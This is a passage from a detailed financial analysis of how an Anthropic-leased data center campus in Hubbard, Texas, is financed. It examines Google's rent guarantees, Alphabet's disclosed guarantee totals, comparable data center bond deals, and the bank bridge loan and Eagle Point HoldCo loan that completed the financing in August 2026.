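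A long enough delay might even end the rent guarantee. Tenants often negotiate a right to leave if the landlord misses a deadline. Dina (2026) reported in *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’* that Anthropic can walk away from the Nscale data center if the funding is late. If Anthropic has a similar right in Hubbard and uses it, it won't have defaulted, and Google will have nothing to cover.

The contracts may protect the lenders better than this, since the lease could require rent from a fixed date even if the building isn't ready, or Google could have separately promised to cover delays. But Wallstreetcn's *Google's Off-Balance Sheet Guarantees Surge Sixfold in Nine Months to $43.8 Billion* (2026), relaying reporting by The Information, cites people familiar with Alphabet's guarantees who said in the summer that those for about ten projects hadn't yet taken effect because the sites were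 unfinished. If Hubbard's guarantee works the same way, the banks bear the construction risk without Google's help.

Most likely, Google gave one guarantee, of rent and electricity payments, and Bloomberg's source described it loosely. The rent repays the senior debt, so the source could reasonably say that Google is backing the debt. Bloomberg also said that Google supports debt payments at many other data centers, whereas Alphabet describes guarantees that let it take over the underlying leases. This suggests that Bloomberg was describing lease guarantees as support for debt.

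The terms could also have changed, since the banks were still negotiating the loan at the end of July and may have asked for more protection before they signed. No one has reported such a change.

### What Alphabet has disclosed

*Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) notes that Alphabet does not name the developers or tenants it covers, but Alphabet does publish totals. The September figures below come from Sean, and the June figures come from Alphabet.

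| Most that Alphabet could have to pay, in billions of dollars | June 30, 2026 | September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed guarantees of data center payments | 43.8 | 48.0 |
| Further guarantees promised but not yet signed | 24.1 | 27.7 |
| Guarantees mainly for power equipment | 7.6 | 22.8 |
| Total | 75.5 | 98.5 |

*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) gives the same September total. The signed data center guarantees grew more than sevenfold in a year, from $6.5 billion in September 2025.

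Alphabet accounts for the signed data center guarantees as credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether somebody else defaults. It publishes the most it could have to pay, shown in the table, and a much smaller "fair value", which is roughly what it would have to pay another company to take over the guarantees. Alphabet estimates the fair value from the chance of default and its own rights under the agreements, and records only that amount as a liability on its balance sheet.

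At the end of June the fair value of the guarantees was $815 million, or about 1.9 cents for each dollar guaranteed. Six months earlier it had been $69 million, or 0.4 cents per dollar. The value per dollar may have risen because the newer guarantees run longer or cover weaker tenants, or because Alphabet changed its estimates.

The liability rose by $746 million in those six months, but Alphabet recorded a loss of only $77 million on these contracts. The most likely explanation is that Alphabet received something of value, such as shares or warrants, when it signed most of the contracts, and recorded that against the new liability. If so, the stake it was promised in Hubbard is a normal part of these deals.

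The totals also suggest that Google guaranteed rent rather than bank debt. Alphabet's signed data center guarantees rose by $4.2 billion in the third quarter, when the Hubbard financing closed. If Google had guaranteed $15 billion of bank debt that quarter, the increase should have been much larger. Guarantees for power equipment rose by $15.2 billion, but they probably don't cover the Nexus debt. Alphabet describes them as mainly helping suppliers order equipment for electricity that it plans to buy itself, and that description would hardly fit if Nexus debt made up about two-thirds of the category.

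If Google signed the Hubbard guarantee in the third quarter, the limit is probably around $4 billion or less, though this is a rough guess. Google may have signed before the end of June, in which case the third-quarter increase doesn't include the Hubbard guarantee. Older guarantees also shrink as tenants pay their rent, so the new guarantee could be larger than the increase, although most of the sites weren't finished and their tenants had probably paid little.

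A $4 billion guarantee would be low for a campus of this size. Wallstreetcn put the combined capacity of the ten or so projects Google has guaranteed at about 2.4 gigawatts. The $43.8 billion in guarantees therefore averages about $18 billion per gigawatt, or $11 billion for a 600-megawatt campus. A much smaller guarantee in Hubbard would fit the reports that Google guaranteed only the minimum the lenders would accept.

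Four important terms remain unpublished:

- The limit. The reports say only that the guarantee is worth billions of dollars.
- The duration. Alphabet's data center guarantees have up to 15 years left to run. The lenders would want Hubbard's to last at least as long as the debt, including any bonds that replace the bridge loan.
- The fee. Nobody has reported a cash payment to Google, so the stake may be all it receives from Nexus.
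- Google's right to take over the leases. Alphabet has this right under its other guarantees and had little reason to give it up in Hubbard, but no report confirms it.

### What Google gets

Google's stake could be worth much more than its guarantee is likely to cost. If the finished campus were worth $20 billion and had $16.3 billion of debt, the owners' share would be worth $3.7 billion, and Google's fifth of that about $740 million. At Alphabet's average of 1.9 cents per dollar guaranteed, a $4 billion guarantee would cost about $75 million. If Hubbard were five times as risky as the average, the guarantee would cost about $375 million, which is still only about half the value of the stake.

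However, the $20 billion is a made-up figure. If the campus were worth only $16 billion, less than its debts, the stake would be worth nothing. That could easily happen if Anthropic stopped paying, which is also when the guarantee would cost Google the most.

Google probably cares more about its chips. Two people familiar with Alphabet's decisions told The Information that the company expects TPU revenue to far exceed the cost of guaranteeing the data centers that house the chips, Wallstreetcn reported. Google kept TPUs in its own data centers for years and is now trying to persuade AI companies to use them instead of Nvidia's chips. Alphabet began recording revenue from selling complete TPU systems only in the second quarter of 2026. Four buildings full of TPUs would be a large order for a new business, and Anthropic can't install them until the campus is built. Google's earnings on the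 Hubbard chips aren't public.

Google also owns part of Anthropic. According to Quartz, it bought roughly 10% for $300 million in 2023 and invested another $2 billion soon afterwards. It committed much more this April. At the end of June, Alphabet held about $124 billion of shares in private companies, most of it in a single company that it did not name. That company is almost certainly Anthropic, given Anthropic's valuation in May, which would make Google's stake worth at least $62 billion. If the Hubbard campus raised Anthropic's value by 1%, Google would gain more than $600 million, several times the estimated cost of the guarantee.

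Part of the benefit to Google's cloud business is direct, because Alphabet counts TPU system sales as cloud revenue. Cloud revenue doubled from a year earlier to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Customers had also signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of future cloud services, which Google needs data centers to deliver. Anthropic's computing in Hubbard doesn't take up space in Google's own buildings, so Google can rent that space to other customers.

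A guarantee was also convenient because Google's cash was unusually stretched. Sean calculated that Alphabet spent $132.0 billion on data centers and other capital projects over the first nine months of 2026, while its operations brought in $127.1 billion.

### The argument about circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer, who spends it on the supplier's products. Google has invested in Anthropic, which will fill Hubbard with chips that Google designed. Anthropic will pay rent to a project in which Google was to own a one-fifth stake, and Google will cover some of that rent if Anthropic can't pay it.

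One worry is that such deals make demand look stronger than it is. If Google invested $10 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spent $6 billion of it on TPUs, Google could report $6 billion in sales funded with its own money. Another is that too much depends on a few companies. According to 金融界, Bloomberg said in its August report that Google's guarantees make investors more comfortable with lending large sums but can concentrate financial risk.

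Google's defenders can argue that it is supporting a campus it expects to profit from without funding it up front. In August, Jordan Chalfin of the research firm CreditSights was not very worried about the total, Wallstreetcn reported. Chalfin said the total was the most Alphabet could lose, and that several things, including the right to take over leases, would reduce the actual loss.

This reply mostly answers the first worry. A guarantee gives Anthropic no cash to spend on TPUs, so it is much less circular than Google's investment in the company. But the banks' willingness to lend $15 billion is weak evidence of real demand, because they insisted on Google's guarantee. Anthropic covering its rent with money from its own customers would be better evidence.

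The reply is less convincing on concentrated risk. If Anthropic failed, Google would have to pay under the guarantee just as its Anthropic shares, stake in Hubbard and chip sales were losing value. Anthropic is also the final user at many of the other sites Google has guaranteed, so Google would probably face those claims at the same time. Alphabet warned in its quarterly filing that it could be left with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy" if its partners failed or the industry ran into trouble.

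The $815 million fair value is an average, so it can hide this risk. It could reflect many small, fairly likely losses or a one-in-twenty chance of losing about $16 billion. If most of the guarantees depend on Anthropic, the second is probably closer to the truth.

Still, Alphabet could afford even a very bad outcome. It had $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, although $80 billion of that was SpaceX shares it couldn't yet sell freely. The Hubbard guarantee would be a small part of the rest, whether its limit is $4 billion or $11 billion. The bigger risk for the banks financing Hubbard is that the contract may not require Google to pay, especially if the buildings are late.

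## How does Google's backing make borrowing easier and cheaper?

With a guarantee from Google, lenders expect to lose less, so more of them are willing to lend and they can charge less interest. Because less of the rent goes to interest, the same rent can repay a larger loan.

Nobody has published the interest rate on Nexus's bridge loan, so outsiders can't directly measure how much Google's backing saves in Hubbard. Published terms for similar projects give a rough idea. They also show that Google's help is limited, because debt with its support still usually sells as high-yield.

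### A smaller expected loss

A lender's expected loss in a year is the chance that the borrower defaults, multiplied by the share of the loan that the lender would lose in a default. Suppose a project has a 4% chance of defaulting in any year, and its lenders would lose half their money if it did. Their expected loss is 4% × 50%, or 2% of the loan a year, so they have to charge about two percentage points above the risk-free rate to break even.

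If a guarantor covers half of whatever the lenders lose, the share lost falls from 50% to 25% and the expected loss from 2% to 1%. The lenders could then charge one percentage point less in interest and be no worse off. On a $14 billion loan, that would save the borrower $140 million a year.

However, a rent guarantee does little about construction problems. If those accounted for half of the 4% chance, the guarantee would reduce the expected loss only to 1.5%, saving $70 million a year on $14 billion.

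The guarantee moves this risk to Google, so it saves money overall only if Google can bear the risk more cheaply than the lenders can. Google probably can, because it knows Anthropic's business well and, unlike a bond fund, could use an empty data center itself.

### More lenders

Many pension funds and insurers limit or avoid lending to companies as young as Anthropic, but they may consider debt that Google backs.

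The number of willing lenders matters a lot for a loan as big as Hubbard's. If each bank kept at most $500 million of the $14 billion bridge loan, Morgan Stanley would need 28 banks. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic's expansion by the research group Epoch AI, lists five other data center sites backed by Google. Their combined debt is $15.2 billion, about the same as the banks are lending to Nexus alone.

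In October 2025, when Google's support was new, TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that had moved into AI data centers, sold $3.2 billion of bonds for its Lake Mariner site with Google's backing. Investors placed orders for more than $10 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). Moody's rated the bonds Ba2 and Fitch rated them BB, both two steps below investment grade. Google's backing therefore attracted plenty of high-yield investors but didn't give TeraWulf access to the much larger investment-grade market.

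### More debt from the same rent

Lenders usually require a project to earn more than it needs for its debt payments. They measure this margin with the debt service coverage ratio, which is the project's income after running costs divided by its debt payments. If lenders require a ratio of 1.3, the project must earn $1.30 after running costs for every dollar of debt payments due that year.

Consider a hypothetical campus that earns $1.5 billion a year in rent after running costs, and whose lenders require this income to be at least 1.3 times its debt payments. It can spend up to $1.5 billion ÷ 1.3, or about $1.154 billion a year, on those payments. If it repays the loan in equal yearly installments over 20 years, each dollar of yearly payment supports $11.47 of debt at 6% interest but only $9.13 at 9%, so the campus can borrow about $13.2 billion at 6% and $10.5 billion at 9%.

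Lenders might also accept a thinner margin if they trust the rent more. The table adds a ratio of 1.2 to show the effect.

| Interest rate | Debt at cover of 1.3 times | Debt at cover of 1.2 times |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $13.2 billion | $14.3 billion |
| 9% | $10.5 billion | $11.4 billion |

If the campus cost $15 billion to build, the owners would have to find $4.5 billion elsewhere in the worst of these cases and only $0.7 billion in the best. For a developer as new as Nexus, that difference could decide whether the campus gets built.

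Real bond contracts use the same measure. Cipher Digital's *Form 8-K* (2026) describes bonds for a data center in Andrews, Texas. Once the site is fully in service, the borrower must repay enough principal every six months to meet a target coverage ratio.

Some contracts require a guarantee for new borrowing. In December 2025, a joint venture between TeraWulf and the startup Fluidstack sold bonds for a campus in Abernathy, Texas. Under the terms in TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), the venture can take on debt for an additional project only if that debt has a qualifying guarantee. The guarantor needs a rating of about A or better, unless the rating agencies confirm that the new debt won't hurt the bonds' rating. Total debt also can't exceed 70% of what the projects cost, so the owners still have to put in their own money even with a good guarantee.

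### What Broadcom's guarantee was worth

The best published evidence on price comes from a guarantee by Broadcom, not Google. According to Epoch AI, a company set up to buy TPUs for Anthropic raised $34.5 billion, mostly from funds managed by Apollo and other big investors. Anthropic leases the chips for five years, and its payments repay the debt. Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of that debt but not the other $4.5 billion.

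The largest portion of the debt backed by Google, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest. The portion without Google's backing pays 8.5%, 2.75 points more. Both depend on the same tenant and chips, so this is a much better comparison than one between two different campuses.

The guarantee can't account for the whole 2.75-point gap, though. The company must repay the supported lenders first, so their debt would have been cheaper even without Broadcom. Epoch AI therefore treated the gap as an upper bound on the guarantee's value. On $14 billion, 2.75 points would be $385 million a year.

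It's unclear whether the figure for Hubbard should be higher or lower. A guarantee of 15 or 20 years of rent could be worth more to lenders than one covering a five-year chip lease, because Anthropic has much more time to run into trouble. But it could also be worth less, because Nexus has to build a power plant and data centers before there is any rent to guarantee, whereas lenders pay for chips as they arrive in batches. This second difference probably matters more during the bridge loan.

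Epoch AI concluded from these deals that a shortage of financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI companies' growth. Investors had lent nearly $50 billion for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. This is good evidence that supplier guarantees can raise a lot of money. But the study, published in August 2026, covers only deals that succeeded. In October, DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, took the high interest rates on debt for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway as a sign that lenders were nervous.

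### What similar data centers paid

The table compares five high-yield data center bond sales and gives specific ratings only for Lake Mariner. Kentucky's bonds had no rating or price in early December 2026.

| Site and date | Tenant | Support for the rent | Size | Rating | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, October 2025 | Fluidstack | Google | $3.2 billion | Ba2 / BB | 7.75% |
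| Abernathy, Texas, December 2025 | Fluidstack | Google | $1.3 billion | High yield | 7.25% |
| Meridian Arc, April 2026 | Fluidstack | Google | $5.7 billion | High yield | 6.25% |
| Andrews, Texas, June 2026 | Amazon | Amazon is the tenant | $810 million | High yield | 6.0% |
| Hawesville, Kentucky, planned for December 2026 | Anthropic | Google | About $5 billion | Not yet set | Not yet set |

The Meridian Arc rate comes from Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Meridian Arc HoldCo’s US$5.7 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2026). Banks marketed the Andrews bonds at a yield of about 6.25%, according to Stanciuc's *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds* (2026). Cipher ended up paying slightly less. The bonds sold at 99.75 cents on the dollar with a 6% coupon, for a yield of just under 6.1%.

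These rates suggest that Google's support made Fluidstack look almost as safe to lenders as Amazon. Meridian Arc's rate was only about 0.2 percentage points higher than the rate the Amazon site got two months later, although Meridian Arc raised seven times as much money.

The comparison is rough because rates across the market also move. Abernathy and Meridian Arc had the same tenant and guarantor, yet Meridian Arc paid a full percentage point less four months later. Some of that may reflect differences between the sites, but investors had probably also become more comfortable with this kind of debt. Cipher paid 7.125% on its own Google-supported bonds in November 2025, according to Cipher Compute's *Indenture* (2025), and about a point less on the Amazon bonds seven months later, but that drop shouldn't all be credited to Amazon.

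Comparison with a deal that lacks Google's support would be a better test. Core Scientific, which isn't among the developers on Epoch AI's list of Google-supported sites, sold $3.3 billion of bonds in May, about two and a half weeks after the Meridian Arc sale was announced (Core Scientific, 2026). Its 7.75% rate was 1.5 points higher than Meridian Arc's, which is about what one might expect a guarantee to save. But the tenants and buildings also differ, so the gap is weak evidence by itself.

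### The Kentucky campus

The Kentucky deal may be the closest match to Hubbard, because Anthropic is the direct tenant there too and Google guarantees its rent. Anthropic has leased about 401 megawatts for 20 years and will pay about $19 billion, or roughly $950 million a year. TeraWulf disclosed in November 2026 that Google had signed three credit support agreements for the leases (Moadel, 2026, *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*). TeraWulf's finance chief, Patrick Fleury, said this would help the company find "competitive long-term debt".

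TeraWulf plans to combine the $5 billion from the bonds with about $1 billion of its own money, according to *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. Debt would cover about five-sixths of the cost. Fleury said it was too early to discuss pricing but mentioned a yield of about 7% on TeraWulf's first project bond. If the Kentucky bonds paid the same, interest would be $350 million a year, a little over a third of the average rent before running costs.

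If TeraWulf's forecasts are right, Google might guarantee the rent in Kentucky for less than a year of a 20-year lease. For each lease, the guarantee starts only when the last data hall is ready, and TeraWulf expects to deliver the halls between late 2027 and the second quarter of 2028. It ends once Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months, which TeraWulf expects in 2028, Faisal reported.

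Google's guarantee ends only if Anthropic earns the required credit rating, by which point it would be a much safer tenant. This limits the risk to bondholders, but Anthropic's finances could still worsen after the guarantee ends. None of the reports say that the guarantee would then resume.

### What Google agreed to in Abernathy

Google's contract for Hubbard is private, but TeraWulf has published the one for Abernathy, signed in September 2025. It probably gives a good idea of what Google is willing to promise, though the Hubbard terms could differ.

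Under TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement*, Google's obligations begin if Fluidstack becomes insolvent or defaults on its rent. Google and the landlord then have 90 days to agree on a new tenant. If they can't, Google owes the rent for those 90 days and gets another 30 days to check that the default meets the contract's definition. Google must then either take over the lease at a reduced rent or pay a termination fee and let the landlord end the lease. The contract caps the fee at an amount that depends on the date.

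Google can pay the fee instead of taking over the lease only if Fluidstack defaults after the first six years of the lease, or if the equipment in the building can use less than half the planned power. The Abernathy bonds mature in December 2030, before the six years are up. So if Fluidstack defaulted during the life of the bonds, Google would have to take over the lease as long as the equipment could use at least half the planned power. This protection is valuable because a lender would much rather have Google as a tenant than a one-time payment and an empty data center.

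If Fluidstack missed payments but wasn't insolvent, Google could also put off its decision by paying the missing rent. The landlord would then have to pursue Fluidstack for the money and pass on whatever it recovered to Google.

If Google pays the termination fee, it can claim a share of the landlord company equal to the fee divided by the total cost of the project. For example, if Google paid $1 billion and the project had cost $2 billion, Google could take half of the company. This makes the guarantee cheaper for Google, at the expense of the other owners.

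The contract ends when the lease expires, Google takes over the lease, or Google pays the termination fee. Google can also cancel on ten business days' notice if the landlord breaks certain promises in a way that seriously harms Google and doesn't fix the breach within that time. Lenders therefore depend partly on the landlord keeping those promises, as well as on Google's ability to pay.

### Why the debt is still high-yield

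Google agreed to support $1.3 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations in Abernathy, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership with Fluidstack*. Google could easily repay that amount, yet the bonds, also for $1.3 billion, sold in the high-yield market. This is mainly because Google supports the lease, not the bonds, and only under certain conditions.

The conditions on Google's backing leave lenders with some risk. Google would pay a reduced rent if it took over the lease, so the landlord would have less money for its lenders. The termination fee might not cover everything the lenders were owed by then, including interest. The fee could also take about six months to arrive, with 90 days for finding a tenant, 30 for checking the default, up to 45 for the landlord's invoice and 15 for payment. The Abernathy borrower set aside some of the bond money in reserves for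 debt payments, which should help it get through such a delay.

A bigger gap in Google's backing is that it doesn't cover construction. In Kentucky, Moadel noted, TeraWulf and its lenders bear the risk of building the campus. At Lake Mariner too, Google's support for each building starts only when that building's lease does. Epoch AI suggested that possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support explain why borrowing for Lake Mariner still cost 7.75%.

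Developers usually offer lenders a separate promise to finish the work. In Abernathy, the joint venture promised up to $100 million if the construction money ran out. That is less than 8% of the bonds, so a large cost overrun could use it up. For the Amazon site, Cipher promised to provide whatever is needed to finish on time, but Cipher is a far smaller company than Google or Amazon and could run short of money itself.

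The Amazon bonds also show that gaps in a guarantee can't be the only reason such debt is high-yield. Amazon owes the rent itself, so lenders don't have to worry about how a guarantor would respond to a default. The bonds were still high-yield, most likely because the site was unfinished and the debt comes due long before the lease ends.

Most of these bonds mature in about five years, while the leases behind them run for 10 to 25. In Abernathy, the borrower repays no principal until the campus is complete, so it will probably still owe most of the money in 2030. It will then have to refinance at whatever interest rate lenders charge.

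If the illustrative campus with $1.5 billion of income borrowed $13.2 billion at 6%, it would still owe about $11.2 billion after its first five yearly payments. If it had to refinance then, with 15 years of rent left, and interest rates for such projects had risen to 9%, new lenders requiring the same cover of 1.3 times would provide only about $9.3 billion. The owners would have to find the missing $1.9 billion or default, even though the tenant had never missed a payment and Google owed nothing.

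Hubbard's bridge loan carries more of this risk because it is meant to last much less than five years and the sale of bonds to replace it has already been delayed.

### How much Nexus might save

An interest saving of one to two percentage points seems plausible for Hubbard, or $140 million to $280 million a year on $14 billion. This range is a guess, based on the 2.75-point upper bound from the chip financing and the 1.5-point gap between Core Scientific and Meridian Arc. The saving could be smaller on the bridge loan, if the banks are mostly worried about construction, and could be larger on the long-term debt that replaces it.

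Nexus also has to pay for the guarantee. In Hubbard, Google was to receive a stake, worth about $740 million in the previous section's example. In Kentucky, Anthropic and TeraWulf pay Google a fee, Faisal reported.

If Nexus repaid $14 billion over 20 years at 6% instead of 7%, its payments would be about $100 million a year lower. That saving would be worth roughly $1.2 billion today, which would easily justify giving up the stake. If the guarantee lowered the rate by only half a point, the saving would be worth less than $600 million, and Nexus would have done better to keep its shares and pay the higher rate.

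The banks would probably have lent less without Google's backing, since they reportedly insisted on a guarantee. Without one, Nexus would probably have had to start with a much smaller loan and fewer buildings.

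## How was the financing completed in August 2026?

On August 19, 2026, Eagle Point announced that its HoldCo loan had completed the financing for the first phase of the campus. Including the banks' money, Nexus could now borrow roughly $16 billion. The banks are providing more than ten times as much as the HoldCo investors, but they have said much less in public, and the date they signed is unclear.

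### The layers of money

The table runs from the safest layer to the riskiest.

| Layer | Amount | Who provides it | Who owes it | Basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge loan | $14 billion | Banks led by Morgan Stanley | Project company | Unnamed sources |
| Revolving credit facility | About $1 billion | The same banks | Project company | Inferred |
| HoldCo loan | About $1.3 billion | Eagle Point and other investors | Holding company | Unnamed source |
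| Owners' equity | Unknown | Nexus's owners, with about 20% expected to go to Google | Nobody | Unnamed sources, for Google's share |

Subtracting the $14 billion bridge loan from the reported $15 billion total leaves about $1 billion for the revolving credit facility. The total is a round number, so the facility could easily be half a billion dollars larger or smaller. According to AskFuzz, an automated news summary, the July reports gave neither the facility's size nor the names of the other banks.

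With the HoldCo loan, the total is about $16.3 billion, which Bloomberg's source rounded to $16 billion. That is the most Nexus can borrow, and it won't owe that much for some time. According to Boolchandani's *Who is really risking their cash on Anthropic’s Texas data center?* (2026), Nexus draws the bridge loan in stages as construction progresses. Developers usually keep a revolving facility for unpredictable needs, such as an early bill from a contractor or a deposit for a gas supplier.

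### Why Nexus went to banks first

TeraWulf and several other developers with Google's support sold bonds to pay for construction, but Nexus took a bank loan first and planned to sell bonds later. In *Bankernas AI-larm*, a Swedish article about the loan, Colliander (2026) called this shift from privately placed bonds to a loan shared among banks remarkable in itself.

One likely reason is that bonds deliver all the money at once. Suppose Nexus needed $14 billion over two years of construction and paid 7% interest either way. If it sold all the bonds on the first day, it would pay $1.96 billion in interest over the two years. If it drew a bank loan evenly instead, it would owe $7 billion on average and pay half as much interest, $980 million. Nexus could invest the unspent bond money and earn perhaps $520 million at 3.7%, which would cut the bank loan's advantage to about $460 million. Banks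 also charge a fee on money they have promised but not yet lent, so the saving would be a little smaller. The saving would end as soon as Nexus replaced the bank loan with bonds.

Bonds would also have taken longer, because Nexus had no credit rating. Banks can do their own analysis and lend without a rating, which suited Nexus because it was already constructing its second building.

Morgan Stanley had already led a similar combination of a bridge loan and revolving facility for Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company. Octus reported in July that Crusoe had arranged about $5.5 billion across the two and also expected to replace the bridge loan with bonds. The Nexus loan is nearly three times as large.

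According to the Financial Times report that Colliander summarizes, Google's guarantee takes effect only when the data center is finished. Until then, the banks depend on Nexus to finish it, and Google's balance sheet gives them little protection. Colliander also cites Global Data Center Hub, an analysis service, which argues that the banks are lending on the strength of Google's balance sheet and that Anthropic's credit matters only in determining whether Google has to pay. That is a fair description once the campus is running.

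### Why the HoldCo loan ranks behind the banks

The holding company that took out the HoldCo loan probably owns little of value besides its shares in the project company. Eagle Point identified the borrower only as a subsidiary of Nexus. It could be Nexus Apex Holdings, which received Eagle Point's earlier loans.

The HoldCo investors are therefore creditors of a shareholder in the project company. A company must pay its own creditors before its shareholders, so the banks are paid first even if no contract requires it. If the holding company defaults, the investors can normally seize its shares in the project company. They would then control the campus, but the project company would still owe the banks up to $15 billion.

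Developers accept this arrangement, and pay extra for it, because it helps them meet the banks' demand for equity. The holding company typically borrows the money and passes it to the project company as equity. The banks can then treat it like money from the owners, because the project company doesn't have to pay it back. This is probably what Eagle Point meant by completing the "capital structure", the mix of debt and equity that pays for a project.

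The HoldCo loan is unlikely to have been enough by itself. With only the $14 billion bridge loan and $1.3 billion from the HoldCo investors, the banks would have a cushion of about 8.5% of the total. TeraWulf plans to cover about a sixth of the cost of its Kentucky campus with its own money. At that ratio, $14 billion of senior debt in Hubbard would need $2.8 billion beneath it, so the owners would have to provide $1.5 billion on top of the HoldCo loan. Some of that could be the value of land and engines that Nexus had already bought. Google's stake may not have brought in any cash, since Google was to receive it in exchange for the guarantee.

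Eagle Point has moved down the order of payment. Its first loan was senior debt secured by the Hubbard land. Banks lending $15 billion would almost certainly demand first claim on that land, so by August Nexus had probably repaid Eagle Point's senior loans or converted them into part of the HoldCo loan. If it converted $300 million of old debt, for example, the HoldCo loan brought in only about $1 billion of new money.

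Nobody has published the HoldCo loan's interest rate, but two other loans give a rough range. The junior part of the debt for Anthropic's chips, which Broadcom doesn't guarantee, pays 8.5%. Eagle Point's early loan to Nexus cost about 14.7%. The HoldCo loan probably costs more than 8.5%, because the campus is unfinished, and less than 14.7%, because Nexus now has a tenant and bank financing. At those rates, the $1.3 billion loan would cost $110 million to $191 million a year.

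Nexus can't pay the interest from rent until at least one building opens, and it estimates it will finish the first in October 2027. The investors may have agreed to add unpaid interest to the debt. At 12%, $1.3 billion would grow to $1.63 billion in two years, and the banks would still be repaid before the investors.

### One dollar of rent

The invented example in the first section split each dollar of rent into 10 cents for running costs, 70 for the senior lenders, 12 for the HoldCo investors and 8 for the owners.

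Anthropic would probably pay its rent into an account that the senior lenders control. Lenders let running costs be paid first because a data center without working cooling soon stops earning rent. By the time Anthropic pays any rent, bondholders may have replaced the banks as the senior lenders.

The 20 cents left after the senior debt can then go to the holding company. If Google owns a fifth of that company, it gets 1.6 of the owners' 8 cents.

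Google might instead own a fifth of the project company, which would also fit the reports of a stake in the data center and power project. In that case, Google would receive a fifth of the 20 cents, or 4 cents, before the money reached the holding company, leaving only 16 cents to cover the 12 cents due to the HoldCo investors. Eagle Point would surely have checked this before lending.

Senior lenders also commonly add a lock-up, which stops the project company from sending money up to the HoldCo when its income after running costs is only slightly above its debt payments. For example, if rent is 8% short, the project company receives 92 cents of each dollar due and has 82 cents left after running costs. It owes the senior lenders 70 cents, and the remaining 12 cents would pay the HoldCo investors in full. But its income after running costs is only 1.17 times its senior debt payment (82 divided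 by 70). If the lock-up applies below 1.2 times, the 12 cents stays in the project company and the HoldCo investors get nothing, even though the senior lenders have been paid in full.

It isn't known whether the Hubbard loans have a lock-up, but it would be surprising if they didn't.

### From advanced talks to a final investment decision

On July 30, CNBC confirmed that Nexus was in advanced talks for the bank loan. According to Newsquawk, the Wall Street Journal reported that the deal could be announced that day. As of August 1, there was no public indication that the banks had signed.

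The Financial Times reported on August 5 that the banks planned to refinance the $15 billion loan as soon as Nexus had drawn it, according to 董 in *AI基建债成了烫手山芋？*. This suggests that the terms were largely settled by then and that Nexus had not yet drawn the full amount.

Eagle Point announced the HoldCo loan two weeks later. According to 金融界, its statement said the loan had recently closed, so the closing may have been some days earlier. The banks had very probably signed by then, because the HoldCo investors would have had little reason to hand over $1.3 billion while the other $15 billion was still in doubt. A half-built campus would be worth very little to them. The banks therefore probably signed between July 30 and August 19, unless they signed before the reporters' sources knew about it.

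Eagle Point also said that Nexus had reached a final investment decision, a developer's commitment to build once the money is in place. In a conventional project this comes before construction, but Nexus had started its first building in January and was due to start its second on June 30. It apparently paid for this work with equity and Eagle Point's earlier loans. Until August, Nexus could have stopped and lost only what it had already spent. With the full financing in place, it could sign contracts for the rest of the phase, including the power plant.

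Jennifer Powers of Eagle Point called reaching this decision in less than a year "a truly remarkable achievement". She did not say when the year began, but Nexus was already planning the campus by June 2025, so she was probably counting from September 2025, when Eagle Point began work on its first loan. Even so, eleven months is fast for a $16 billion financing by a company with no finished projects.

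Ivan Van der Walt, Nexus's chief executive, said Eagle Point had helped "at a critical moment" but gave no details. The moment was probably critical because Nexus had two buildings to pay for, and the banks may have refused to release their money until the HoldCo loan was in place.

### What made the HoldCo loan easier to arrange

Bloomberg's source said the deal became easier to arrange after Anthropic won the competition to be the main tenant and Google agreed to provide its guarantee. Having a tenant helped because without one there would be no rent to pass up to the holding company.

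The guarantee would help the HoldCo investors even though it may cover only what the banks are owed. If Anthropic stopped paying after the campus opened, Google's money would keep the senior debt out of default, and the banks would have no reason to seize the campus. The HoldCo investors could then wait for a new tenant.

The guarantee should also leave more money for them when nothing goes wrong. If it lowers the interest rate on $14 billion of senior debt by one percentage point, the project saves $140 million a year, which is about what a year's interest on the HoldCo loan would be at 11%.

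None of this helps during construction, when the guarantee isn't in force. If Nexus ran out of money halfway through, the HoldCo investors would take losses before the banks did.

### What the companies have confirmed

Eagle Point has confirmed that it was "a lead investor" in a HoldCo loan to a Nexus subsidiary, as w.media reported, and that the loan completed the financing of the first phase. Van der Walt's remarks confirm Nexus's side of that. The claim that Eagle Point was the largest single investor comes from Bloomberg's source, who was not authorized to discuss a private deal. So does the figure of $1.3 billion. Powers did not name the tenant in the announcement, referring only to "leading hyperscalers and large language models". (Hyperscalers are companies that run very large data centers.)

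Eagle Point could be the largest investor in the $1.3 billion loan and still hold much less than half of it. If six investors took part, just over a sixth, or about $220 million, could be enough. Some headlines gave the impression that Eagle Point lent the whole amount, which would be about 9% of the $14 billion it manages, a large bet on one unfinished site.

BTW Media listed the price, length and covenants of the bank loan among the terms that were undisclosed at the start of August. (Covenants are the promises a borrower makes to its lenders.) They were still private after the closing, as were several other terms that would show how safe the financing is:

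- When the bridge loan falls due. The less time Nexus has, the more it depends on the bond market being open when it needs to refinance.
- Whether the bridge loan's interest rate rises over time. Banks often include such increases to encourage a borrower to refinance quickly.
- Who pays if construction costs more than planned. A promise from Nexus's owners would be worth only as much as their spare cash.
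- How much equity the owners have put in, and whether any of it came from Google.
- Whether the HoldCo investors receive interest in cash before the campus opens. If they do, somebody has to set that money aside now.

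## What happened to the plan to replace the bank loan with bonds?

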